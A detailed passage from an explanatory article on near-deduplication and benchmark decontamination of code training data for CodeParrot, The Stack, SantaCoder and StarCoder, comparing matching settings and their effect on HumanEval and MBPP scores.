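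Which files the program keeps depends partly on their order. If it had reached D before C, it would have kept D instead. The groups also depend on which files enter the index first, according to a comment in the code. The program does not prioritize the newest version, the original repository or the most popular project.

The grouping can also leave near-duplicates behind. Suppose B matches A and joins its group, and a later file, E, matches B but not A. B then becomes the base of a second group. E is removed, but A and B both stay in the dataset even though they match each other, because the base of a group is always kept.

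### What the new step removed

In June 2022, Hugging Face uploaded near-deduplicated training and validation sets with 3.56 million and 111,000 files. If they came from the earlier collection of 5.36 million files, near-deduplication removed about 31% of the files that had survived exact matching. This is an estimate from the dataset sizes, because Hugging Face's documentation does not give the number of files removed.

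A second pair of datasets points to a similar share. These belong to a revised version of the data with stricter filters, which for example drop many test and configuration files. The training set labelled "more filtering" has 3.89 million files, while Hugging Face's *codeparrot-train-v2-near-dedup* has 2.77 million, or 29% fewer. The comparison assumes that the two sets differ only in near-deduplication, as their names suggest. (The revised guide repeats the old figure of 70% for the whole cleaning process, which can't be right for this dataset. It contains only about 14% as many files as the raw data.)

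The surviving near-duplicates probably lowered the original models' validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of files held out from training. Hugging Face set aside about 1% of the cleaned files for validation and trained on the rest, so any near-duplicate of a validation file was almost certainly in the training set. By the estimate above, roughly a third of the validation files or more would have had a near-duplicate there. The models' loss on those files would be lower than on new code, for the reason Allamanis had described. The HumanEval scores don't have this problem, because the benchmark's tasks did not come from the same collection.

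It is much less clear whether removing the extra copies improved the code CodeParrot writes. The scores in the revised guide seem to come from models trained without near-deduplication, although they appear below a description of it. The small model's scores are the same as in the original guide, and the large model's card names the cleaned dataset from which Hugging Face had removed only exact matches.

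There was at least one attempt to train on the new data. Around mid-2022, Loubna Ben Allal, who worked on CodeParrot at Hugging Face, uploaded a small model called *codeparrot-small-near-dedup*. Its 28-byte description is too short to include her training method or a comparison with the original small model. The model is also not among the ten listed on Hugging Face's *CodeParrot* page. Even if it scored higher than the original, the new data might not be the reason, because the guide's training instructions had also changed to include a faster training system from Nvidia.

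Later in 2022, *The Stack* adopted most of CodeParrot's settings and ran a controlled comparison of models trained on Python data with and without near-duplicates.

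## The Stack: a controlled test of near-deduplication

In 2022, the BigCode project tested near-deduplication on Python files from The Stack, a much larger collection than CodeParrot's. The team trained the same small model several times, changing only the data.

### The collection

The team extracted the names of 220.9 million repositories from GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, using events from January 2015 to March 2022. It downloaded 137.4 million of them. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The table gives the file counts from *The Stack* for the steps after the download.

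| Stage | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All files in the downloaded repositories | 51.76 billion | not given |
| Without exact duplicates | 5.28 billion | 92.4 TB |
| In 30 popular programming languages | 1.63 billion | 29.6 TB |
| With a permissive licence | 317 million | 3.1 TB |
| Without near-duplicates | 195 million | 1.5 TB |

The BigCode team found exact duplicates by comparing the hashes that Git assigns to files. About one file in ten was distinct, compared with one in five in the study by Lopes and colleagues. Forks probably explain much of the difference, because Lopes and colleagues skipped them and the BigCode team does not describe doing so.

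A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, sets few conditions on reusing code. The team's detector found no licence in more than 80% of repositories. The same file can appear in many repositories, so the team kept it if at least one of them had a permissive licence. This rule favours widely copied code, because the team would keep a library file with hundreds of copies even if only one was in an MIT-licensed repository.

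For near-deduplication, the team mostly reused CodeParrot's settings, but it also dropped files with fewer than ten tokens, which CodeParrot's script keeps. This step removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume. The removed files were larger on average, at about 14 KB compared with 7 KB for the remaining files.

The volume figure is probably too low. In C++, near-deduplication apparently removed 47% of the files but only 4% of the volume. In version 1.1 of the dataset, which used a revised list of licences, C++ lost 49% of its files and 69% of its volume. The sizes for TypeScript and Ruby changed similarly, so the original sizes for these three languages look like a mistake. Over all 30 languages, version 1.1 lost 41% of its files and 64% of its volume. Python's figures barely changed between versions, so the problem does not affect the experiment.

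### Training with and without near-duplicates

The team prepared four versions of the Python data: files under any licence and files under permissive licences, each with and without near-duplicates. A fifth dataset was CodeParrot's near-deduplicated training set. None of the five contained exact duplicates, and all were cleaned with the rules OpenAI used for Codex, such as limits on line length.

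Each model had 350 million parameters and was trained from scratch for 300,000 steps. Each step used 384 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so every model processed 235.9 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its dataset.

The team then tested the models on HumanEval and on the 500 test problems of MBPP. Each model wrote 200 programs per problem at each of two temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks the next token). The team reported the better of the two results. For MBPP, the prompt included one of the problem's three tests.

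Held-out files from The Stack would have been a poor test because, as Allamanis had described, the training data could contain near-duplicates of them. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* warns that near-duplicates can leak into the test set if users split the data themselves. Even the card for the near-deduplicated version includes this warning.

Scores in the table are percentages. The rows marked "benchmark files removed" come from runs made after the team found HumanEval problems in its training data.

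| Python training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10.99 | 15.94 | 27.21 | 11.60 | 23.13 | 44.99 |
| Permissive, near-deduplicated | 13.94 | 22.36 | 37.00 | 15.94 | 31.70 | 54.69 |
| Same, benchmark files removed | 12.89 | 22.26 | 36.01 | – | – | – |
| All licences | 13.11 | 21.77 | 36.67 | 17.41 | 33.09 | 53.59 |
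| All licences, near-deduplicated | 16.60 | 27.82 | 44.00 | 22.99 | 39.62 | 61.00 |
| Same, benchmark files removed | 17.34 | 27.64 | 45.52 | 21.82 | 37.55 | 58.28 |
| CodeParrot, near-deduplicated | 11.23 | 18.16 | 30.37 | 6.31 | 21.50 | 45.44 |

Near-deduplication raised all twelve scores. On HumanEval, pass@100 rose from 27.21% to 37.00% with permissive data, a gain of about 16 problems out of 164, and from 36.67% to 44.00% with all licences. Pass@1 rose less, by 3.0 and 3.5 points. On MBPP, pass@1 rose by 4.3 points with permissive data and 5.6 with all licences, and pass@100 rose by 9.7 and 7.4 points.

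Near-deduplication made up for having much less data. Before cleaning, the near-deduplicated permissive set was 80 GB, and the all-licence set with near-duplicates was 738 GB. The model trained on the smaller set did slightly better on HumanEval at every k. On MBPP, it scored 1.5 points lower at pass@1 and 1.1 points higher at pass@100.

Near-deduplication also affected the team's other main conclusion, that permissively licensed code is enough to match earlier models of similar size. At pass@100 on HumanEval, a 300-million-parameter Codex model had scored 36.27% and a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model 35.19%. The model trained on permissively licensed code reached that level only after near-deduplication. Without it, leaving out code under other licences would have appeared to lower the score by eight or nine points.

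CodeParrot's data and The Stack's permissive set had both been near-deduplicated, so the CodeParrot run compares two sources of data. The model trained on CodeParrot's data scored 6.6 points lower on HumanEval at pass@100 than the model trained on the permissive set, and 9.3 points lower on MBPP. The team concluded that the BigQuery copy of GitHub is not enough for a competitive model. The size of CodeParrot's training set is a likely reason for the lower scores, since it has 3.6 million files, against 15 million in the permissive set before cleaning.

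The same run supports Hugging Face's explanation that the original CodeParrot models did badly because they were trained on too few tokens. The largest of them had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on about 41 billion tokens, and had a pass@1 of 4.0%. The model in this run had less than a quarter of the parameters but was trained on almost six times as many tokens, and its pass@1 was 11.2%. Near-deduplication may also account for some of the difference.

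The October 2022 preprint of *The Stack* has the same scores as the later version. In both versions, the team acknowledges that it had wrongly classed three families of licences as permissive. Files under those licences made up less than 0.5% of the permissive Python data, and the team did not repeat the experiments. The abstract of *The Stack* in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2023) still describes the benefit of near-deduplication as significant "across all experiments".

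### How many passes each run made

Every run had the same token budget, so models trained on smaller datasets made more passes over them. The team did not publish the number of passes, but the dataset sizes allow a rough estimate.

The missing figure is the number of bytes of code per token. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a later language model, describes a code dataset derived from The Stack that holds 882 GB and about 250 billion tokens, or about 3.5 bytes per token. The table applies that ratio to the Python data. Two rows need a further assumption. The size of the near-deduplicated all-licence set is unpublished, so its estimate is based on the assumption that near-deduplication shrank the all-licence set by the same proportion as the permissive set. The CodeParrot estimate is based on the cleaned dataset's 14 billion tokens and the assumption that near-deduplication removed a third of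 them.

| Python training data | Estimated tokens in the dataset | Estimated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 54 billion | 4 |
| Permissive, near-deduplicated | 23 billion | 10 |
| All licences | 211 billion | 1 |
| All licences, near-deduplicated | 89 billion | 3 |
| CodeParrot, near-deduplicated | 9 billion | 25 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the team measured these sizes (except CodeParrot's) before applying the cleaning rules. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) trained a later model on 35 billion tokens of Python, in two passes over a filtered and near-deduplicated set from The Stack. At 17.5 billion tokens a pass, the budget of 235.9 billion would cover more than 13 passes.

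So the better model in each pair made more passes over its files. Suppose a file in the permissive set has nine near-duplicates. In the run with near-duplicates, the model processes some version of that file about 43 times (ten versions, a little over four passes each) and a file with no near-duplicates about four times. If near-deduplication keeps one version of the first file, the model processes each file about ten times.

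Near-duplicates made up 58% of the permissive Python data by volume, so about 137 billion of the 236 billion training tokens in the first run came from surplus copies, and about 99 billion came from files that near-deduplication would have kept. In the second run, all 236 billion came from those files.

The experiment can't separate two explanations for the gain. Heavy repetition of some files may harm the model, as the research on repeated text cited in the paper suggests, or the copies may be merely useless and the gain may come entirely from extra training on distinct files. Another run on the near-deduplicated data, stopped at about 99 billion tokens, could have helped. The copies would have been harmful if that model had done better than the one trained with near-duplicates, and merely useless if the two had matched.

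A developer with a fixed training budget has the same reason to near-deduplicate either way, since it gave a better model for the same amount of training. The test does not cover a developer with so little distinct code that removing copies would mean training for dozens of passes over the rest. CodeParrot's roughly 25 passes may partly explain its low scores, but its data also came from a different source.

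Near-deduplication also lowered the average file size. In the permissive Python data, the files it removed averaged about 13 KB and those it kept about 5 KB. HumanEval and MBPP require short, self-contained functions, so a model trained on shorter files might do better on them for that reason alone. The team did not run a comparison that removed the same amount of long but distinct code.

### Benchmark problems in the training data

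The team discovered late in the project that some of its training sets contained benchmark problems. It searched each set for the exact text of the HumanEval and MBPP problem descriptions and counted the files with at least one match.

| Python training data | Files with HumanEval text | Files with MBPP text |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 336 | 0 |
| Permissive, near-deduplicated | 292 | 0 |
| All licences | 338 | 1 |
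| All licences, near-deduplicated | 291 | 1 |
| CodeParrot, near-deduplicated | 0 | 0 |

Near-deduplication removed only 13% or 14% of the files containing HumanEval text, compared with 36% of all permissively licensed Python files. This is unsurprising because the method compares training files only with one another.

CodeParrot's set had no matches, which also makes it unlikely that a leak affected its published scores. Any leak would have had to involve reworded problems or files that near-deduplication happened to remove.

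Near-deduplication left fewer files with benchmark text, but the model trained on each of them more often, so the file counts alone do not rule out overlap as the source of the gain. In the permissive data, exposures to these files rose from about 1,500 before near-deduplication (336 files at about four passes) to about 3,000 after it (292 files at about ten passes). Near-deduplication may therefore have doubled the model's exposure to HumanEval.

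The retraining is better evidence. The team deleted the matching files from the two near-deduplicated sets and trained a new model on each. The model trained on permissively licensed data scored about one point lower on HumanEval at both pass@1 and pass@100, while the model trained on all licences scored 0.7 and 1.5 points higher, respectively. If the first models had relied on memorised answers, both new models should have done worse.

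Most of the gain from near-deduplication remained after files matching HumanEval were removed. The model trained on near-deduplicated, permissively licensed data without these files reached a pass@100 of 36.01%, 8.8 points above the model trained with near-duplicates. With all licences, the difference was 8.9 points. These comparisons favour the models trained with near-duplicates, because their data still contained the HumanEval files.

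MBPP scores also rose with near-deduplication, by 4.3 points at pass@1 and 9.7 at pass@100, even though neither version of the permissive data had any files with MBPP text.

The team was surprised that the overlap mattered so little. They suggested that a small model is unlikely to memorise training data and that few files were involved.

### Chance, reworded problems and larger models

The team published one run for each dataset, so the results don't directly measure how much scores vary by chance. The retraining gives a rough idea. Deleting 292 files from the near-deduplicated permissive set removes about one file in 50,000, which should hardly affect a model's general ability, yet HumanEval scores moved by up to 1.5 points. On MBPP, the all-licence model lost 2.7 points at pass@100 after the team deleted only one file with MBPP text. A single file can hold many problems, but the model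 would have trained on it only about three times, so chance is a more likely cause of the drop.

By that standard, the gains of 7 to 10 points at pass@100 are too large and too consistent to be chance. Some individual results are less certain. After benchmark files are removed, the gain in HumanEval pass@1 with permissive data shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.9, and the gain in MBPP pass@100 with all licences from 7.4 to 4.7. Repeated runs with different random seeds would have shown how much of this was noise.

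The team also did not train a model on data that kept the near-duplicates but excluded the benchmark files, so the experiment cannot show how much the HumanEval files added to the scores of the models trained with near-duplicates.

An exact text search misses solutions posted without the original description and problems that have been reworded. This matters most for MBPP. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* points out that many MBPP tasks resemble exercises on LeetCode, a website for practising programming: task 601 is essentially LeetCode's problem 646, and task 604 is close to problem 151. GitHub holds many solutions to such exercises.

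Solutions by different people usually differ enough in their text to remain after near-deduplication. With a fixed token budget, the model trains on each one more than twice as often as before. Some of the MBPP gain could come from this extra training on nearly identical tasks, and deleting exact matches would not have revealed it.

If the result on overlap arose because small models memorise little, it may not apply to larger ones. A model with billions of parameters can memorise more, so the same 292 files might raise its score noticeably. The team called for tests with larger models and with languages other than Python. Ben Allal and colleagues removed training files that contained test problems from HumanEval, MBPP and two other benchmarks before they began their experiments with SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on Python, Java and JavaScript.

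## SantaCoder: how strict the matching should be

In *The Stack*, near-deduplication raised pass@100 by 7 to 10 points. It used single-token shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.85, settings mostly taken from CodeParrot. For SantaCoder, a code model from December 2022, Ben Allal and colleagues measured how often that matching made errors. They switched to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, which removes more files, and trained a model to test whether the stricter filter helped.

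### Why single tokens match unrelated files

Here are two short Python functions:

```python
def solve(x, y):
    while y:
        x, y = y, x % y
    return x
```

```python
def solve(x, y):
    while x >= y:
        x -= y
    return x
```

For positive whole numbers, the first function finds the greatest common divisor of x and y, and the second finds the remainder of x divided by y. The matching ignores operators and punctuation, so both functions reduce to the same six words: def, solve, x, y, while and return. Their single-token similarity is 1.0, and a program that keeps one file per group would delete one of them.

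With five-token shingles, the functions have nine and seven shingles and share only two, "def solve x y while" and "y x y return x". The similarity drops to 2/14, or 0.14.

Python has few keywords and programmers reuse names like "self" and "data", so even long, unrelated files can have a fairly high single-token similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing flags some of these pairs even when they are below the threshold. With the 25 bands of 10 rows from the first section, it flags 14% of pairs at 0.6. Suppose a collection has 100 pairs at 0.9 and 1,000 pairs at 0.6. The program flags practically all of the 100 close pairs and about 140 of the others, so more than half of its matches are wrong. If longer shingles lower the similarity of those 1,000 pairs to 0.2, it flags almost none of them.

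### The calibration on 200,000 files

Ben Allal and colleagues took 200,000 Python files from The Stack before near-deduplication, grouped them under different settings, and compared the groups with the files' real Jaccard similarities. A false positive is a file in a group whose real similarity to the others is below the threshold. A false negative is a near-duplicate that the grouping misses.

With single tokens and a threshold of 0.85, about 20% of the matches were false positives. As in CodeParrot, a second check of the real similarity restored these files in The Stack, but it also used single tokens. It would restore a file with a similarity of 0.80, but not our remainder function, whose single-token similarity to the other function is 1.0. The 20% figure probably excludes such matches.

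Longer shingles reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Suppose someone copies a file with 200 distinct words and 1,000 distinct five-token shingles, and renames a variable that occurs 40 times. Only one of the 200 words changes, so the single-token similarity is 199/201, or 0.99. But each occurrence of the variable belongs to five shingles. If the occurrences are spread out, the new name changes 200 shingles, and the five-token similarity is 800/1,200, or 0.67.

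The table compares both settings on these pairs and on the "mean" and "average" functions from the first section, assuming that the program measures every similarity exactly.

| Pair | Single tokens, threshold 0.85 | Five-token shingles, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor and remainder | 1.0, wrongly matched | 0.14, kept apart |
| Long file and copy with a renamed variable | 0.99, matched | 0.67, missed |
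| "mean" and "average" | 0.75, missed | 0.5, missed |

Lowering the threshold recovers some of the lost matches. With five-token shingles, the long file could differ from its copy in about 16 scattered words before the similarity fell below 0.85, and in about 35 before it fell below 0.7.

Ben Allal and colleagues judged five-token shingles with a threshold of 0.7 to be a good balance. This setting removed a further 16% to 20% of files. It missed more of the less similar pairs, but the share it missed among files with a real similarity above 0.85 fell from 35% to 24%. A lower threshold should reduce these misses, because hashing tuned to 0.85 misses many pairs just above that value.

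Even so, 24% is surprisingly high, because with 25 bands of 10 rows, hashing alone should miss fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.85. The paper does not specify the shingle length for the "real" similarity. If it uses single tokens, copies like our long file would count as misses, which could explain much of the gap.

The team found good matches at similarities as low as 0.65, and changing the threshold had little effect on the error rates, so the threshold of 0.7 is not a natural boundary either.

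BigCode could later skip the second check because there were fewer false matches. In *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, Mou writes that treating every match as a duplicate gave the best models, but the post has no scores for this comparison.

Near-deduplication is harder to run than most filters because it needs an index of the whole collection, while most filters can judge each file by itself. The SantaCoder team needed about 10 hours to process 42 million Java files with ordinary parallel processing on one system, and less than 40 minutes with a distributed version on comparable hardware. Training one of the experimental models took 3.1 days on 96 GPUs.

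### Other data and other purposes

The best settings depend on the data. Lee and colleagues had already used five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8 for English text. But *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested shingles of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 15 words on news articles, and three-word shingles grouped the copies most accurately. Ben Allal and colleagues give error rates only for lengths of one and five, so a length of three might have worked as well for code.

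Later code models did not all use the same threshold. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a threshold of 0.7 and a check of the actual similarity, while *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) uses 0.85. BigCode applied a "stronger near-deduplication strategy" to version 1.2 of The Stack, and reused SantaCoder's settings for StarCoder.

The right threshold also depends on which mistake does more harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes screening tasks for the later stages of a language model's training. Two training tasks counted as duplicates only at a similarity of 0.95, but 0.80 was enough if one of the pair came from an evaluation. Wrongly deleting a task loses a little training data, whereas missing a copy of a test problem can inflate a score.

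### Training with the stricter filter

Ben Allal and colleagues trained the baseline model on 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript code from The Stack, which BigCode had already near-deduplicated with the old settings. The dataset also contained no known benchmark files, so word-for-word leaks are unlikely to explain any gain.

The team didn't have time to start again from the raw files, so they applied the new filter to this dataset. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing more files, but not the full effect of more accurate matching, because a file like our remainder function stayed deleted if the old filter had removed it.

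The stricter filter reduced the data to 216 GB. Python shrank by 18%, Java by 20% and JavaScript by 21%. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens, so the model with less data again made more passes over it. At the 3.5 bytes per token assumed for The Stack, it made about 1.9 passes instead of 1.5, a much smaller difference than in the earlier experiment.

The team tested the models with MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and a checked subset of MBPP into other languages. Unlike the MBPP prompts in The Stack's evaluation, these prompts did not include any of the tests used to check whether a program is correct. The paper reports all scores as percentages rounded to whole points.

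| Benchmark and language | pass@1, baseline | pass@1, stricter filter | pass@100, baseline | pass@100, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Java | 10 | 13 | 35 | 38 |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 12 | 14 | 33 | 37 |
| HumanEval, Python | 12 | 13 | 36 | 37 |
| MBPP, Java | 23 | 23 | 54 | 55 |
| MBPP, JavaScript | 25 | 26 | 64 | 66 |
| MBPP, Python | 27 | 31 | 67 | 71 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, by one to four points, and one stayed the same. All six pass@10 scores rose too, by one to three points. (The paper's text puts the gain on HumanEval at 1 to 3 points, while its table has a gain of 4 for JavaScript at pass@100. Rounding may explain the difference.)

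The results were less consistent on a second task, line infilling. The team hid one line of a working solution and measured how often the model reproduced it exactly. The share of exact matches rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for Java and from 0.42 to 0.45 for Python, but fell from 0.61 to 0.57 for JavaScript. Unlike running the program, this test counts a correct line as a failure if it differs from the original. The solutions also came from one of OpenAI's Codex models, so the score partly measures how similar a model's code is to Codex's.

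The stricter filter had almost no effect on scores for documenting Python functions, with a BLEU of 17.65 compared with 17.67 for the baseline. Ben Allal and colleagues noticed that these scores tended to rise with the share of Python in the training data, which the filter hardly changed.

### How large the gains are next to chance

As with The Stack, the team trained only one model per setting, and a gain of one point on HumanEval means solving fewer than two more problems.

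Another filter in the same study gives a rough idea of the noise. It removed files that the tokenizer split into unusually short pieces, only 4% to 5% of the data. The team judged its effect on these benchmarks neutral, yet individual pass@1 and pass@100 scores moved by up to two points in either direction. Five of the stricter filter's twelve changes were larger than two points.

The consistency of the gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons are not independent. Pass@1 and pass@100 measure the same model on the same problems, and the Java and JavaScript problems are translations of the Python ones. If the baseline run happened to be slightly worse than usual, most of the comparisons would show a gain.

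The remaining filters help show whether the gain came simply from less data. The table gives the average pass@100 over the three languages.

| Training data | Size | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 268 GB | 34.7 | 61.7 |
| Tokenizer filter | 254 GB | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Comments filter | 216 GB | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Stricter near-deduplication | 216 GB | 37.3 | 64.0 |
| GitHub stars filter | 83 GB | 30.3 | 57.0 |

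The comments filter dropped files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the characters. By coincidence, it removed almost the same amount of data as the stricter near-deduplication. The model trained on near-deduplicated data scored higher than the one trained on comment-filtered data on ten of the twelve pass@1 and pass@100 results. The two exceptions were for Python on HumanEval. Some of the difference may come from the mix of languages, because the comments filter removed more JavaScript and less Python. But this comparison is the best evidence in the study that it matters which files a filter removes.

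### Popular repositories made a worse dataset

The stars filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars on GitHub, on the theory that popular projects contain better code. It removed 69% of the data, far more than any other filter. Pass@100 fell by three to five points in every language on both benchmarks, and line infilling got worse in all three languages.

The smaller dataset may account for some of this. By the same estimate as before, the model made about five passes over its data, compared with 1.5 for the baseline. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that the data's lower quality also played a part, because the HumanEval scores diverged early in training. The model would have finished its first pass about a fifth of the way through training, and repetition can't have caused a gap that opened before then. Five passes also need not do much harm, since the best model in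 the permissively licensed comparison for The Stack had made about ten.

The paper does not explain why starred code would be worse for training. One possibility is that large, popular projects contain less of the short, self-contained code that HumanEval and MBPP call for, while homework and practice repositories, which rarely collect stars, contain more. If so, the result says more about these benchmarks than about the quality of popular code. (Documentation scores actually rose with the stars filter, from 17.67 to 18.04, but it had also raised the share of Python.)

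Deleting data does not help by itself. Near-deduplication usually leaves a similar file for each one it deletes, whereas the GitHub stars filter removes whole repositories, including code with nothing similar elsewhere in the dataset.

### The final model

The team combined stricter near-deduplication with the comments filter to train the model it released as SantaCoder, and doubled the training to 236 billion tokens. Pass@100 on HumanEval reached 41% for Java, 47% for JavaScript and 49% for Python. The model trained with stricter near-deduplication alone had scored 38%, 37% and 37%.

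SantaCoder also beat InCoder in all three languages, although InCoder has six times as many parameters. InCoder's developers had removed only exact duplicates, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of deduplication. Ben Allal and colleagues credit the longer training for much of SantaCoder's improvement over the experimental models. To separate the effect of longer training from that of the filters, they would also have needed to train a model on the baseline data for 236 billion tokens.

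## StarCoder and StarCoder2: deduplication and decontamination as separate steps

SantaCoder's successor, StarCoderBase, had 15.5 billion parameters, 14 times as many as SantaCoder. BigCode released it in May 2023 together with StarCoder, a version with extra training on Python. StarCoder2 followed in 2024. For both generations, the developers ran near-deduplication and decontamination separately. Near-deduplication compared training files with one another, and decontamination compared them with the text of benchmark problems.

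### StarCoder's pipeline

Li and colleagues prepared StarCoder's source code in five steps:

1. They removed near-duplicates from The Stack v1.2, using the five-token shingles and the threshold of 0.7 that the SantaCoder team had settled on.
2. They selected 86 programming languages. Volunteers inspected samples from 300 file extensions, and the team excluded 36 of these.
3. They filtered out files that were mostly data or markup, such as web pages with little visible text.
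4. They removed files that contained benchmark problems.
5. They replaced passwords, email addresses and other personal information with placeholders.

For Python, near-deduplication left 12.96 million files. The filters and decontamination removed about 95,600 of those, but only 558 because of benchmark text.

The training set also included Jupyter notebooks, which mix code, text and results. Li and colleagues converted them into two formats, plain scripts and a structured sequence of text, code and output, and near-deduplicated both. The number of scripts fell from 1.43 million to about 914,000 by the end of the pipeline. The team intentionally left many notebooks in the data twice, once in each format.

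The team did not near-deduplicate GitHub issues, which are discussion threads about bugs and requests, because it thought duplicates were unlikely. It removed bot comments and the text that email programs add to replies, which were probably the most repetitive parts of the threads.

### Commits without near-deduplication

A commit is a saved change to a repository, with a short message describing it. Li and colleagues collected about 4 TB of commits that each changed a single file, but ran out of time to near-deduplicate them. They reduced the data in other ways:

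- They kept a random half of the data.
- They removed very long files, commits with empty messages and commits that looked automatic.
- They kept only half of the commits that changed one or two lines, and a tenth of those that spanned 200 lines or more.
- In 80% of the remaining examples, they replaced the full file with the changed lines and up to 32 lines on either side.

None of these steps compares one commit with another, but the last one removes a lot of repetition. Each example contains the code before and after the change, so 20 commits to the same file would produce 40 nearly identical copies of it. If only a fifth of the examples included the full file, the number would drop to about eight. The team said it did this to avoid using computing power to teach the model to copy.

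The resulting commit data totaled 64 GB. The team gave it half its natural weight, so it made up about 4% of the training data. The remaining duplicates therefore probably did little or no harm, though the team did not measure this.

### The Stack v2

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a much larger dataset for StarCoder2. They took the code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, instead of downloading it from GitHub. They used the latest revision of each repository's main branch and kept only one copy when repositories had identical contents. Unlike the first version, The Stack v2 includes files for which the team found no licence.

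| | The Stack v1.2 | The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before near-deduplication | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.7 TB | 32.1 TB |
| Share removed | 58% | 52% |
| Source code in the largest model's training set | 0.68 TB | about 2.4 TB |

The sizes before near-deduplication come from ServiceNow's *Announcing StarCoder2 and The Stack v2, a BigCode collaboration*. The sizes after it come from BigCode for v1.2 and Hugging Face for v2. (Hugging Face's own figure for the first version is 2.9 TB, which would put the share removed at 55%.)

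The 32.1 TB is smaller than the team intended. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Hugging Face discovered while building The Stack v3 that a bug had made v2's near-deduplication discard too many files. The article does not give the number of files lost.

Near-deduplication halved the data, but later steps removed more than nine-tenths of what was left. HTML shrank from 2.4 TB to 0.1 TB. The team also cut Java and JavaScript to 200 GB each so they would not outweigh the other large languages.

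The quality filters ran after near-deduplication, according to a reply in shawn0wang's discussion *what different between the-stack-v2-train-full-ids and the-stack-v2-dedup*. This order can lose code unnecessarily. If deduplication keeps a file with a 1,200-character line and removes its near-duplicate, the long-line filter then deletes the remaining file, although the other copy might have passed. CodeParrot's script filters first, which avoids this problem but means filtering more files.

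StarCoder2's developers extended near-deduplication to more sources and replaced the commits with pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project.

| Source | StarCoder: near-deduplicated | StarCoder2: near-deduplicated | StarCoder2: decontaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | yes | yes | yes |
| Notebooks | yes | yes | yes |
| Issues | no | yes | yes |
| Commits | no | not used | not used |
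| Pull requests | discussions only, no | yes | yes |
| Documentation | not used | yes | no |
| Stack Overflow, OpenWebMath | not used | no | yes |
| arXiv papers, Wikipedia, small maths and coding datasets | not used | no | no |

Notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site, were especially repetitive. Near-deduplication removed 78% of them, probably because users often copy and edit each other's work. For documentation, Lozhkov and colleagues compared pages within each website, because many contained little besides the same navigation bars.

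### Which copy stays, and what happens to its repository

StarCoder's training data joined unrelated files at random. StarCoder2's developers instead trained the model on whole repositories so that it could learn how files in a project relate to each other. But near-deduplication removes individual files, which can leave gaps in a repository.

The rule for choosing which duplicate to keep reduces this problem. In each group of duplicates, Lozhkov and colleagues preferred the file from the repository with more stars and forks, and broke ties by latest commit date.

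Suppose a popular repository has ten files, and three less popular ones each contain lightly edited copies of all ten. If the program kept a random file from each group of near-duplicates, each repository would keep two or three files on average. If it keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, all ten files stay together in the popular repository, and the other three repositories lose theirs.

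After near-deduplication and filtering, the team put the remaining files back into their repositories and arranged each repository's files in random order. These repositories can still be incomplete. If a small project includes a copy of a well-known library, deduplication will probably remove that copy, leaving calls to functions defined in another training example. If a famous project includes an obscure library, deduplication may instead keep the project's copy and remove the files from the library's own repository.

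Gaps like these may have mattered little during most of training. StarCoder2 first trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, enough for about four average-sized Python files at 3.5 bytes per token. Only a later stage used sequences of 16,000 tokens.

The SantaCoder team had found that training only on repositories with at least five stars made the model worse. That result is not a strong objection to ranking by stars here, because the ranking is used only to choose which of several similar files to keep.

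The StarCoder2 paper does not include licence among its criteria for choosing which duplicate to keep. Deduplication can therefore keep an unlicensed copy from a popular repository and remove a permissively licensed one. A developer who later selects only permissively licensed files would then lose that code altogether. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a newer rule in which a permissive licence is the third criterion, after stars and forks.

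### Searching for benchmark text

For decontamination, Li and colleagues searched StarCoder's code for text from five benchmarks. They removed any file that contained one of the following:

- a docstring (the description inside a Python function) or a solution from HumanEval or MBPP
- a docstring from APPS, a larger collection of Python problems
- a question from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems
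- a prompt from DS-1000, which has 1,000 data science problems based on Stack Overflow questions

Python had the most matches, with 558 files, or about one in 23,000. *The Stack* had reported 292 files with HumanEval text in its near-deduplicated, permissively licensed Python data, but that search covered only the descriptions from two benchmarks.

Lozhkov and colleagues searched for the same material in StarCoder2's data, but removed all whitespace before comparing, so they could also find copies with different indentation or line breaks.

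HumanEval's rolling_max problem shows what this change achieves. The function receives a list of numbers and returns the largest value so far at each position, so [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 3, 3]. In the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, the description ends like this:

```
found until given moment
in the sequence.
```

Suppose a student posts the problem on GitHub with the official solution. The student's editor indents the code by two spaces instead of four and breaks the description at a different word:

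```
found until given moment in
the sequence.
```

If the search is for the complete docstring or solution, StarCoder's version finds neither because the whitespace differs. StarCoder2's version finds the file because, without whitespace, both endings become "founduntilgivenmomentinthesequence."

Now suppose another student moves the description into ordinary Python comments:

```
# found until given moment
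# in the sequence.
```

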